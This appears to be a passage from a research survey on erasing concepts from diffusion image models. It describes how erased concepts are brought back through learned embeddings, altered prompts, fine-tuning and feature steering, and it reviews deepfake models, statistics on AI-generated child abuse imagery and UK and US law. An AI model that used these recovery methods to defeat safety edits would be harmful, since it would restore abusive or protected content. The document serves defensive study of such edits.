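The claim fails against someone who can change the weights. The transcoder takes the same inputs and produces the same kind of output as the layer it imitates, and the developers of all four test models have published the original layers. BLOCK leaves the rest of the image network unchanged, so putting the original layer back would restore the old behaviour. Even if a company applied BLOCK before its first release and kept the original layer secret, a user could still retrain the model on pictures of the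 concept. Kumar and colleagues tested BLOCK only against altered prompts, which can't replace a layer. It resisted them better than the other edits did.

The ESD paper similarly claimed in 2023 that a user with access to the weights could not circumvent the erasure. *OPSD-Erase* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) makes a more cautious claim. It aims for erasure that survives the model's release, but explicitly excludes users who retrain the model, because retraining can in principle bring back any erased concept. The term "persistent" is accurate for a user who downloads an edited model and only types prompts.

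### Redirecting the picture instead of the word

Edits to attention, text encoders and input layers change how the model responds to text, but the denoiser may still be able to finish a half-formed Van Gogh if it starts from one. *VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains the denoiser to turn such a picture into something else.

They start from pairs of pictures. The source $x^{\text{src}}$ shows the concept, and its counterpart $x^{\text{ref}}$ is an edited version with the same layout and content but without the concept. For Van Gogh, the team made ten realistic-looking versions of each of 100 pictures. For Taylor Swift, they replaced the face with that of an invented person. Training adds noise to the source in the usual way, $x_t=\alpha_tx^{\text{src}}+\sigma_t\epsilon$, where $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the shares of picture and noise at step $t$. The denoiser then learns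 to predict whatever noise would make the clean picture come out as the counterpart:

$$\epsilon^{\text{redir}}=\frac{x_t-\alpha_tx^{\text{ref}}}{\sigma_t}=\epsilon+\frac{\alpha_t}{\sigma_t}\left(x^{\text{src}}-x^{\text{ref}}\right)$$

In the right-hand form, the target is the real noise plus the difference between the two pictures, so the denoiser learns to treat Van Gogh's brushwork as noise and remove it.

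The full loss applies this target twice, once with the source's prompt and once with an empty one:

$$L=\lambda_c\lVert\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,C)-\epsilon^{\text{redir}}\rVert^2+\lambda_u\lVert\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)-\epsilon^{\text{redir}}\rVert^2+\lambda_rL_{\text{retain}}$$

The empty-prompt term distinguishes VisualErase from methods that only redirect a word. It is also risky, because classifier-free guidance uses the empty-prompt prediction for every image the model generates. The retention term $L_{\text{retain}}$ therefore keeps the model's predictions on the counterparts close to the original model's.

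On Stable Diffusion 1.4, a style classifier attributed 76% of pictures from Van Gogh prompts to him before erasure and none after VisualErase. The figure was also zero after STEREO and 2% after ESD, so the three methods perform almost equally on ordinary prompts. VisualErase did less general damage than STEREO. Its FID on everyday captions was 14.7, compared with 14.0 for the original model and 15.8 for STEREO, and its CLIP score was 26.5, compared with 26.6 and 26.0. It also resisted all seven methods tested for recovering the style, including one that uses no text.

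The method needs a suitable counterpart for every training picture, which is easier to find for some concepts than for others. A painting has an obvious realistic version, and a nude figure can be given clothes. For churches, the developer would have to choose a replacement, and a barn, a town hall and an empty lawn would probably each damage the model's pictures of chapels in different ways.

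## Whether an erased concept is gone

A developer who erases "church" usually checks the result by asking the model for churches. If it draws barns and lawns instead, the developer may conclude that it no longer contains the concept. That conclusion rests on four claims:

1. The edited model draws no churches for the tested prompts.
2. It would draw none for any other prompt.
3. No other input, such as a learned embedding or a half-finished picture, would make it draw one.
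4. A model that draws no church for any input has no information about churches left in its weights.

Ordinary evaluations support only the claim about tested prompts. An erasure can miss a paraphrase, as the worked example of a UCE edit showed. The claim about the weights is the hardest to test, because any model that can draw towers and pointed windows already has most of the parts of a church. A workable definition is that an erased model still contains a concept if restoring the concept takes less help than teaching it to a similar model that never learned it.

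A coherent picture of something else is also weak evidence that a concept is gone. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, point out that diffusion models draw coherent pictures even when the prompt is a random string of letters. If an edited model draws a barn when asked for a church, it may have lost the concept of a church, or the edit may be steering it away from that concept.

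### Avoidance and destruction

Lu and colleagues call these two possibilities guidance-based avoidance and destruction-based removal. Avoidance changes how the prompt guides the denoiser. The model stops drawing churches when the prompt names them, but it could still draw one from another kind of input. Destruction makes pictures of churches unlikely whatever the input.

Destruction and avoidance should look different as an edit gets stronger. After destruction, the prompt still guides the model towards churches, so the model should consistently draw the closest thing it still can. After avoidance, the prompt loses its influence, so the pictures should vary as if there were no prompt. Lu and colleagues found roughly this pattern. Two methods that they class as destructive tended to converge on one replacement, while ESD gave more varied pictures. They acknowledge that this sign is unreliable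 because avoidance can also produce a consistent replacement. UCE is designed to do so whenever the developer chooses a specific anchor.

### Seven methods under several probes

Lu and colleagues tested seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ten objects, including churches, and three painters' styles. Four were UCE, STEREO and the two versions of ESD. The fifth, RECE, repeats a UCE-style edit on embeddings that still bring the concept back. The sixth, gradient ascent, trains the model to get worse at predicting the noise added to pictures of the concept. The seventh, the task-vector method, trains a copy of the model to draw more of the concept, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction.

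Besides tracking the replacements, the team used three kinds of probe. They searched for learned embeddings (textual inversion) or altered prompts that would bring the concept back. They supplied visual context by masking part of a picture or letting the original model run the first steps of generation. They also added extra noise during generation, which might lead the edited model to produce the concept by chance. The table gives the share of pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased concept and, in the last column, its accuracy on unrelated concepts.

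| Method | Ordinary prompts | Learned embedding | Altered prompt | Original model runs 10 of 50 steps | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 26.8% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 21.0% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 7.2% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 16.6% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 10.3% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
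| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

All seven methods pass the ordinary test, but they differ widely in how well they resist a learned embedding. It brought the concept back in 71.2% of pictures after UCE and 6.3% after STEREO. STEREO's greater resistance came with more damage to unrelated concepts, which the edited model drew correctly 52.8% of the time, compared with 75.0% after UCE.

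A damaged model gets worse at drawing everything, including the erased concept. General damage may therefore account for some of STEREO's resistance, but it can't account for most of it. If the embedding's success had fallen only as much as accuracy on unrelated concepts, it would have been about 50%.

The other probes make the division between avoidance and destruction less clear. With STEREO, the concept appeared in 3.2% of pictures when the original model ran the first five steps, but in 21.2% when it ran the first ten. The task-vector method resisted learned embeddings, yet its model could still recognisably fill in a masked part of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. In one example, extra noise produced a church after both a learned embedding and an altered prompt had failed. Lu and colleagues themselves say the division isn't absolute. It seems safer to treat destruction as a matter of degree,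 and to be wary of any claim that rests on one failed probe.

The extra-noise figures probably overstate the model's tendency to produce the erased concept, because the team ran this probe several times and kept the picture that best matched the concept. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) allowed one attempt per prompt, on a partly different set of methods, and a detector found the concept in only 4% of pictures.

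It also matters which model a learned embedding comes from. In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) erased ten everyday classes, such as cats and ships, from Stable Diffusion 1.4 using ESD, UCE and Receler, a method that trains against prompts designed to bring the concept back. An object detector found the requested class in 96% of the unmodified model's pictures. After erasure, it found the class in the following shares of pictures.

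| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Altered prompt | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Embedding learned on the original model | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Embedding learned on the erased model | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |

Receler's training protected it against altered prompts and against embeddings from the original model, but much less against embeddings fitted to the erased model (last row). The search for those embeddings may have found a way to produce the concept that the edit didn't block, or it may have fitted the example pictures so closely that the embedding supplied what the model had lost. The benchmark results don't show which happened.

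Weng and colleagues also built a defence, IRECE, which uses attention maps to find where an erased concept is forming and replaces that part of the latent with noise. In the benchmark's hardest setting, it lowered the share of pictures with the erased class from 93–95% to 35–54%. But anyone with the weights can skip this step, as they can with the suppression methods.

### Harmless training can restore a concept

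Further training can bring back an erased concept even when the training data doesn't include it. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) call this concept resurgence in *Unstable Unlearning*. They erased concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with seven methods, then fine-tuned each edited model on randomly chosen concepts of the same kind. For example, after erasing 100 celebrities, they trained the model on pictures of other celebrities. This imitates a user who adapts a downloaded model for an ordinary purpose and isn't trying to undo the erasure.

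The table gives the share of pictures that showed the erased concept before and after this training. The objects were cars, ships and birds, which the team erased together.

| Method | 100 celebrities | Three objects | Iron Man |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14% → 95% | 19% → 99% | 0% → 10% |
| SDD | 56% → 97% | 0% → 36% | 0% → 10% |
| EraseDiff | 0% → 69% | 0% → 100% | 0% → 37% |
| SHS | 8% → 89% | 40% → 100% | 0% → 13% |
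| SalUn | 36% → 94% | 83% → 91% | 0% → 10% |
| MACE | 4% → 39% | 5% → 3% | 10% → 27% |
| UCE | 0% → 0% | 2% → 3% | 0% → 0% |

Some of these erasures, such as SalUn's on objects, had barely worked to begin with. But ESD and EraseDiff had suppressed most of the celebrities, and training on other people brought most of those celebrities back.

UCE hardly changed, although in the tests by Lu and colleagues it was the method most vulnerable to learned embeddings. An erasure can therefore last without being thorough. Training on pictures of other celebrities probably does little to change how UCE redirects a name. The model can keep its ability to draw the person even though the name is redirected.

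Which version of ESD is more robust also depends on the test. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that ESD-x was about four times as robust to fine-tuning as ESD-u, and suggests that this is because ordinary fine-tuning updates the same weights that ESD-u changes. But ESD-u did better against learned embeddings.

An erased concept can also return when the user asks for something else. In one example from Suriyakumar and colleagues, a fine-tuned model drew a car, the erased concept, when prompted for an aeroplane. They found such cases with the erasure methods ESD, UCE, MACE and SDD.

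To explain resurgence, the team analysed a much simpler model in which the denoiser is a single matrix $W$ that predicts the noise as $Wx_t$. The gradient of its training loss is

$$\nabla_W L=2\left(W\Sigma_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,I\right)$$

where $\Sigma_t$ is the average of $x_tx_t^\top$ over the noisy training pictures. Let $P$ be the projection onto the directions that represent the erased concept. A perfect erasure makes $PW=0$, which leaves

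$$P\,\nabla_W L=-2\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,P$$

This is not zero, so the next round of training changes the weights in the same directions that the erasure cleared. Suriyakumar and colleagues prove a lower bound on this effect and conclude that the concept will inevitably resurge to some extent whenever the directions of the new training overlap with those of the erased concept.

The result shows why cleared weights don't stay cleared, but not why a particular actor's face comes back. The remaining gradient is the same whatever the training pictures show, and it only trains the model to remove noise in the cleared directions, not to draw a church there.

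Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, looked for the cause in the attention heads of the real model. They fine-tuned unedited copies on unrelated concepts with three common methods and measured how much each head's output changed. If the columns of $U_0$ and $U$ are the $r$ main directions of a head's output before and after training, their similarity is

$$\frac{\lVert U_0^\top U\rVert_F^2}{r}$$

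where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 if the two sets span the same space and 0 if they are at right angles. Some heads stayed nearly the same throughout. After the team fine-tuned erased models, the outputs of these stable heads were closer to the original model's than those of other heads were. An erasure that relies on them is therefore on poor ground, because later training tends to restore their old behaviour.

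Li and colleagues' method, SHACE, keeps the weights of the stable heads fixed during erasure, so erasure has to change the other heads instead. They report that this made erased concepts less likely to return under several kinds of fine-tuning. SHACE is meant to withstand training on unrelated concepts, and doesn't address a user who deliberately retrains the model on the erased one.

Resurgence also makes it hard to say who is responsible for what an adapted model generates. Suriyakumar and colleagues ask whether a developer must erase a concept irrevocably or whether responsibility passes to the user who accidentally brings it back. Users can hardly guard against a return they weren't warned about, so a developer who advertises an erasure should at least test whether it survives ordinary fine-tuning and publish the result.

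### Adding the original model's response

Shi and colleagues tried to bring concepts back without changing the prompt or the weights. Their audit, SAE-Audit, uses sparse autoencoders, networks that split a layer's activations into separate features, much as BLOCK's transcoder does. They ran the original and the edited model on pairs of prompts that differed only in the target, such as a cat or a dog on the same pavement. They then picked out features that responded to cats in the original model but responded weakly after the erasure. During generation they added the original model's average response on those features to the edited model:

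$$h'=h+\alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the activation at one patch, $v$ is the direction built from the chosen features, and $\alpha$ is its strength. The direction stayed the same for every test prompt.

The audit tested six erasure methods on 13 concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4, for 78 combinations. Eleven had too few cases to test, mostly because the edited model still drew the concept. For the other 67, the main control placed the same values on randomly chosen features. A combination counted as recovered if the real direction beat the random one in a statistical test and a detector found the concept at least 20 percentage points more often.

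Shi and colleagues ran every audit twice, using a different rule for choosing the layers each time. They recovered the concept in 22 combinations with one rule and 37 with the other. Their main table shows 40 because it takes the stronger of the two results for each combination, on test scenes that both runs shared. The 40 is a fair count of the combinations in which at least one of two attempts worked, but it overstates what a single audit would find. The contrast with the random control doesn't depend on this choice. Under the more successful rule, the detector found the concept in 40% of pictures on average with the real direction and in 2% with the random one.

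Even with the stronger result for each combination, the audit mostly failed on styles. It recovered 5 of 19 style combinations, compared with 26 of 28 for objects and nudity and 9 of 20 for copyrighted characters and logos. All five concerned Georges Seurat, who painted in small dots, a technique called pointillism. The audit had mostly recovered this technique rather than Seurat's own style. When the team gave the classifier "a pointillist painting" as an alternative label, the share of pictures it attributed to Seurat fell from 94% to 19% after ESD-x and from 78% to 22% after UCE.

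A simpler direction, the average difference between activations with and without the style, brought back the brushwork of Van Gogh, Monet and Ernst Ludwig Kirchner, so these null results don't show that the erasures destroyed the styles. A style may involve too many features for a direction built from a few dozen of them to capture.

The researchers call the main results exploratory because they made some design choices after seeing test results. They therefore repeated the test for cats erased with UCE, using new scenes and fixing everything in advance. With the real direction, the detector found a cat in 7 of 48 pictures (15%), compared with 76% for the same combination in the main results. With the random direction, it found none. Part of the gap between 15% and 76% arises because the new test kept every prompt, including those on which the original model failed (it passed on only 21 of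 48).

Three people also judged a sample of the cat pictures. They found a recognisable cat in the requested scene in 10 of 20 pictures with the real direction and in 1 of 20 with the random one. In other pictures, the detector sometimes responded to fragments, such as a patch of fur with no cat. A small trial on FLUX was inconclusive, with 11 detections out of 48 for the real direction and 8 for the random one.

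### Does recovery prove that the concept was still there?

When fine-tuning a model on pictures of an erased concept brings the concept back, this is evidence that the model retained it only if restoring it took less training than learning it from scratch. The same kind of fine-tuning can teach a model something it has never seen, such as one particular cat. Researchers often infer from a concept's return that it was in the model all along. In *Erased or Dormant?* (2025), Liu and Zhang restored erased concepts by fine-tuning on pictures of them, and concluded that erasure often leaves the underlying representations "largely intact".

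Learned embeddings supply less information than fine-tuning, but still some. An embedding fitted to photographs of churches might lead a model that had truly lost the concept to assemble a church from towers, stone walls and windows, much as the larger embeddings of de Wilde and colleagues produced prostate scans. Methods that work back from an example picture without any text have the same weakness. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *TINA+* that an unconstrained search of this kind can make even a network with random weights reproduce the target.

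The directions in SAE-Audit come from the original model's response to the concept. When Shi and colleagues added a cat direction to a model with cats erased and asked for dogs, a detector found cats in 29 of 40 pictures, against 3 of 40 with the random direction, so the cat direction could introduce a cat that the prompt hadn't mentioned. In another check, they switched off the chosen features without adding anything from the original model, and no cats returned. They therefore leave open how much the edited model had retained.

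How much a recovery proves depends on how much the test itself supplies.

| Test | What it supplies about churches | Evidence that the model kept the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Altered prompt | Words, but no picture | Strong |
| Fine-tuning on other concepts | Pictures of other things | Strong for one person's face, weaker for objects with common parts |
| Learned embedding | A short list of numbers fitted to pictures of churches | Moderate |
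| Half-finished picture | The rough layout of a church | Weak |
| Direction from the original model | The original model's response to churches | Weak |
| Fine-tuning on the concept | Pictures of churches | Very weak without a comparison |

The control that would settle the matter is a model of the same design, trained on the same data with the concept left out. A researcher would run the same test with the same effort on both models and compare the results:

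$$\Delta=R(\theta_{\text{erased}})-R(\theta_{\text{never}})$$

Here $R$ is the share of pictures that show the concept, $\theta_{\text{erased}}$ are the weights of the erased model, and $\theta_{\text{never}}$ are those of the model that never learned the concept. Both models receive the same help, so a large difference in $R$ must come from something the erased model kept. If the difference is close to zero under many different tests, the concept is gone for practical purposes.

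Random controls can't replace this comparison. A random direction shows only that the choice of direction matters. A network with random weights is too weak a baseline, because it can't draw towers or windows either.

The control is expensive for a large model, as Stability AI's retraining for Stable Diffusion 2.0 suggests, and a filter would miss churches in the background of photographs whose captions don't mention them. In a cheaper version, a researcher could teach an invented object to a copy of Stable Diffusion, erase it, and run the same tests on that copy and on the original, which never learned the object. The result might not fully apply to churches, since a model may store a concept added later differently from one learned in its main training.

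Without such a comparison, the celebrity experiments are the best evidence that a concept can survive erasure. Photographs of other people can't supply a particular actor's face, so when the face returned after ESD, the edited weights must have held enough information to draw it. The evidence for UCE is weaker. Its high score with learned embeddings is consistent with UCE redirecting the concept's name and leaving the concept intact, but part of that score may come from the embeddings.

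### Working out what a developer erased

Comparing a model's weights before and after an erasure can reveal which concepts the developer removed and how many. TRACER, a method presented in *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026), infers this from the original weights, the edited weights and a list of words that includes the erased ones. The user doesn't need to know the erasure method or generate any pictures.

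TRACER subtracts the original matrix $W$ from the edited matrix $W'$ and measures how much of the change each word on the list accounts for. In the simplest case, with one changed matrix and one candidate word, the score is

$$\phi(x)=\frac{\lVert \Delta W\,x\rVert^2}{\lVert\Delta W\rVert_F^2},\qquad \Delta W=W'-W$$

where $x$ is the word's embedding, scaled to length one. In the earlier worked example of a UCE edit, "church" scores 1, "chapel" 0.36 and "building" 0. The edit also changed the output for "chapel", but the score still identifies "church" as the target.

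Real edits change many matrices, so TRACER combines the evidence from all of them and gives less weight to directions that most words share. To find several concepts, it first selects the word that explains the most, then repeatedly selects the word that explains the most of what remains. The number of erased concepts is usually the number of words selected before the leading candidate suddenly stops standing out from the rest.

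Deng and colleagues tested TRACER on models from which they had erased between one and 20 everyday objects. They counted a result as correct only if it included every erased concept and no others. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, TRACER was correct every time for ten of twelve erasure methods. The exceptions were ESD with five concepts erased and ConceptPrune with ten, where it was correct 94% of the time. It was also correct every time for both methods tested on FLUX.

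Another way to find erased concepts is to generate pictures of every candidate with the original and edited models and compare them, but this is slow and doesn't reliably distinguish erased concepts from related ones that the erasure damaged. When UCE had erased five concepts and the researchers revealed that number, comparing pictures identified 37% of the erased concepts, while TRACER identified all of them.

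TRACER needs the original weights for comparison, so it can't be used if a company erases a concept before the model's first release and doesn't share those weights. The tests also used models whose weights had changed only through erasure. If the developer had also fine-tuned the model for other purposes, the difference between the weights would include both changes, and the erased concepts would probably be harder to identify.

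Such a tool could expose undisclosed censorship. Lu and colleagues warn that erasure could suppress culturally or politically significant concepts, and a company that did this would have little reason to announce it. A journalist with a list of politicians, protests and banned symbols could check in seconds whether any had been erased from an edited version of a public model.

The same check could reveal whom an edit was meant to protect. Deng and colleagues give the example of a provider that erases a few people's identities for privacy. The original model can draw those people and many others, so it doesn't reveal which ones the provider protected, but the change in the weights may. A harasser could then use the original model to draw them. The provider might hide the real names by erasing decoys as well, but a censor could also use decoys to hide what it erased.

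## Models adapted to make abusive images of real people and children

The training that restores an erased concept can also teach a model a new one, such as an art style or the user's own dog. Harmful specialisation means adapting a model to depict a particular person without their consent, or to produce images that the law prohibits, such as images of child sexual abuse. Specialisation is harmless when, for example, an actor trains an adapter on her own face for a film poster.

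Making abusive images with a specialised model differs from typing an abusive prompt into a general one. The general model's developer trained it to draw almost anything, and the abuse begins with the user's request. Somebody chose the specialised model's training pictures to make abusive images possible, and everyone who downloads the file can reuse that work. This difference affects who is responsible and which safeguards can help, since refusing prompts doesn't stop someone from using an adapter on their own computer.

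It is not always clear which models count as adapted for abuse. In *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026) note that some general models can produce explicit images without any adaptation. A user may also combine several files that are each harmless alone. One test they discuss is how much an adaptation adds to what the base model could already do. Measuring this directly would mean generating abusive images with both models, which is often a crime.

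### Deepfake models on public sites

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, counted publicly downloadable models specialised to draw an identifiable person. They call these "deepfake models", whether or not the pictures are sexual. On Civitai, a site for sharing image models, uploaders can label a model "Celebrity". The team collected the records of all 34,439 models with that label up to December 2024, four in five of which were LoRAs. People had downloaded the models 14.9 million times since the site opened in November 2022.

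The team then collected a smaller set of 15,349 Stable Diffusion and FLUX models from Civitai and Hugging Face, a larger site for AI models of all kinds, leaving out those with few downloads. They labelled each model by hand, using its name and description. About 2,080 models in this set were deepfake models, and 96% of those depicted women, with gender inferred from names. The pattern was similar in the larger collection, where 97 of the 100 most downloaded models depicted women.

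Deepfakes made up 7% of the Stable Diffusion models in the smaller set and 29% of the FLUX models. Among FLUX adapters uploaded to Civitai in December 2024, the share was 44%. Some of the people depicted were not famous. More than 1,000 of the "Celebrity" models had a label referring to Instagram, and one depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 followers there. One user had uploaded 975 models, less than 3% of the total, and about half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one. Banning the most active accounts would therefore help but leave many models online.

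It is harder to tell how many of these models were meant for sexual images. In the large collection, 14.5% had the label "sexy", 0.2% "nude" and 0.1% "nsfw" (not safe for work). The explicit labels probably understate the number, because Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people and uploaders therefore had a reason to hide that purpose. But "sexy" could also describe an ordinary fashion photograph. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons, so they could not check what the models produced.

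Downloads are also a poor measure of harm, because someone might download dozens of models and never use them, or make thousands of pictures with just one. The study misses models that people keep to themselves or share privately, which probably include the worst. It also depends on uploaders using the "Celebrity" label correctly, and the smaller set may count a model twice if it was on both sites.

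Hugging Face prohibited content published without the explicit consent of the people it represents. Yet the site hosted nearly 200 deepfake models, and none of the model descriptions that the team examined mentioned consent. Civitai prohibited suggestive images of real people but did not clearly prohibit models that could make them, so a model could stay up if its sample pictures were acceptable. Both sites let people ask for a model's removal, but people can only ask if they know that a model of them exists.

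Civitai was stricter about depictions of children and banned photorealistic ones. Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed to make them, and the company reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse images. This suggests that a platform can keep openly labelled models off its site if it looks for them, though a study based on labels and descriptions would miss disguised models. These rules and counts date from December 2024 and may have changed since.

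### Images, reports and victims

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a UK charity that finds online child sexual abuse material and works to get it removed, counted 6,310 AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. These figures don't measure how many models can make such images.

That comparison is somewhat misleading, because 2025 was a low year for still images. IWF's *'Dangerous' AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) gives a total of 8,029 images and videos for 2025, 14% more than in 2024. The Home Office factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* reports that 3,443 of the items found in 2025 were videos, up 26,385%, which implies only about 13 the year before. Still images must therefore have fallen by about a third, from roughly 7,000 in 2024 to roughly 4,600 in 2025. But 6,310 images in six months is a steep rise even compared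 with 2024.

These are counts of material that analysts found and, as IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) explains for the 2025 total, assessed as showing realistic abuse. The counts can rise because more images are circulating, because analysts search more widely, or because they find one large collection. They exclude images that offenders make but never share, so they are a minimum for the number that exist.

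The US figures count reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse that companies must notify when they become aware of child sexual abuse material on their services. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, cite more than 440,000 reports of AI-generated material related to child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2025, compared with 7,000 in 2023 and 2024.

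A sixtyfold increase in reports doesn't mean a sixtyfold increase in images, because one report can cover many files and several reports can concern the same file. The total also jumps when a large company starts scanning for such material or changes how it fills in the form. AI developers search their training data for known abuse images and have to report what they find. If such reports count as AI-related, the total includes photographs that weren't AI-generated. The US and UK figures therefore can't be added together or used to compare the two countries.

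A third count comes from children, who can report nude or sexual images of themselves to Report Remove, a UK service run by the IWF and Childline. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* gives 420 reports in the first half of 2026 of images that children believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of these images may have been made with ordinary photo editing. The number is small because a child has to know about both the image and the service. In a survey cited by Kale and colleagues, one in 17 US teenagers aged 13 to 17 said they had been a victim of deepfake nudes. Surveys depend on what people know and are willing to say, but they come closer to counting victims than the other figures do.

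### Filtering children out of the training data

Removing known abuse images from the training data is necessary but not enough to prevent a model from generating such images, because a model can combine things that it learned separately. Kale and colleagues demonstrated this with harmless features. They trained models on pictures of people with blonde hair and separate pictures of people wearing glasses. The models could then draw blonde people with glasses, even though the training data contained no such pictures.

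Child-safety organisations therefore recommend keeping pictures of children out of datasets that contain adult sexual content, and companies including OpenAI, Google and Meta have pledged to follow their recommendations. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a developer tries to remove every child from the data. They chose to filter out children because "person under 18" is easier to define than sexually explicit conduct. Removing all people would be safer, but few users would want a general image model that can't draw a person.

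The first problem was that no filter caught every child. The team compared more than 20 automatic ways of finding children in pictures and captions, and the best found 94% of them. In a collection of billions of images, the 6% it missed would still amount to millions of pictures of children.

They then trained versions of Stable Diffusion on filtered and unfiltered data. Since they could not lawfully or ethically test for abuse images, they used a child wearing glasses as a stand-in. The filter removes children but leaves glasses, just as a developer might remove children but leave adult content. People judged whether each generated picture showed a child with glasses.

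The team measured difficulty by the number of attempts a user would need. If each attempt succeeds with probability $r$, the number needed to succeed at least once with probability $\alpha$ is the smallest $n$ for which

$$1-(1-r)^n\ge\alpha$$

For example, if one attempt in ten succeeds, a user needs 22 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success. A filter that cuts the success rate from 50% to 10% only raises the number of attempts needed from 4 to 22. Generating an image takes seconds, so this would hardly delay a determined user.

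After filtering, the stand-in picture took only a few more attempts to produce, and the children in the pictures looked older. Creţu and colleagues conclude that current filters give limited protection when a company keeps the model on its own servers, and none when it releases the weights. Someone with the weights can train the model further on pictures of children, and this worked even when the original filter had been perfect.

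The filter also made the models worse for ordinary users. They had more trouble drawing playgrounds, and drawing young women when prompted with "woman" or "mother". This resembles the damage that erasure does to neighbouring concepts.

A child with glasses is an imperfect stand-in. Glasses are small and appear in many kinds of photographs, so a model may combine them with a child more easily than it would the content the filter is meant to block. The team also kept Stable Diffusion's text encoder, which had already learned about children from other data. Training every part of the model on filtered data might give a better result, though only for a hosted service.

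### The law on specialised models

Even if a developer can't stop people from adapting an open model, the law can punish those who adapt or distribute it for abuse. UK law already covered AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, but a Home Office factsheet published in May 2026 describes the models made to produce them as not yet illegal. It reports that one web page linked to optimised models that imitated 128 named victims of abuse.

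The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence in England and Wales to make or adapt a "thing" for use in creating child sexual abuse images, or to possess or supply such a thing. The word covers programs, services and information in electronic form, which would include an adapter file. The maximum sentence is five years. A person has a defence if they received the file without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time, or if they had no reason to suspect what it was. The Act contains similar offences for Scotland and Northern Ireland.

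Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates a separate offence of making, adapting or supplying a tool for generating fake intimate images ("purported intimate images" in the Act). The maximum sentence is three years. Unlike the offence about child abuse images, it doesn't cover merely possessing such a tool. The maker or supplier has a defence if they took all reasonable steps to stop people from using the tool without the depicted person's consent.

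The provisions have taken effect at different times. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* set the date for the offence of creating a fake intimate image, and the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* gives the status of the others.

| UK provision | Status |
|---|---|
| Creating a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or asking someone to create one | In force since 6 February 2026 |
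| Making, adapting or supplying a generator of fake intimate images | In force since 29 June 2026 |
| Making, adapting, possessing or supplying a generator of child sexual abuse images | Not in force as of 25 August 2026 |
| Power to create a defence for authorised testing | In force since 29 June 2026, but the scheme was not yet operating in November |

The most serious offence about models therefore still had no start date in late August. Ministers have to set one by regulations under the Act's commencement rules, with separate decisions for Scotland and Northern Ireland.

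According to the factsheet, the offence about child abuse images will not criminalise AI developers, because it targets people who optimise models to make such images. A general model that someone else misuses would normally fall outside the phrase "made or adapted for use". But the factsheet is the government's explanation, and a court would have to apply the Act itself. Mai and colleagues found no prosecutions in either England and Wales or the United States that show how much evidence of intent a court would require. A file found on a computer would be much harder to judge without context such as an advertisement or an incriminating file name.

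The offence about intimate images deals with part of this problem. It applies a test of whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think that someone had made or supplied the tool to create such images. A seller who advertises an app for undressing people in photographs can't avoid liability just by calling it an art project. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (October 2026) gives police guidance on the offence.

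Platforms that host users' files are not liable under either offence for storing a generator if they did not know what it was and promptly removed it once they did. This protection is reasonable for a site with a huge number of files, but on its own it gives the site little reason to look for generators. A duty to search has to come from other law, such as the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires many services to take proportionate measures against illegal content.

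US law is narrower and varies by state. Mai and colleagues explain that the Supreme Court held in 2002 that purely synthetic images of child abuse are protected speech unless they are obscene or depict an actual, identifiable child. Congress responded in 2003 with a law against obscene synthetic images. Federal law has no offence of making a model or tool for producing them, but some states do:

- Texas prohibits developing or distributing an AI system with the sole intent of producing child sexual abuse material. The word "sole" could make this difficult to prove for a model with any other plausible use.
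- Tennessee prohibits knowingly making, possessing or distributing tools designed for that purpose.
- Minnesota prohibits websites, software and other services from letting users "nudify" pictures of identifiable people. It makes an exception for tools that require substantial technical or artistic skill from the user.

The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to distribute an intimate image of an adult without that person's consent, but not to create or possess one. Platforms must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The law doesn't require anyone to delete the model that made the image.

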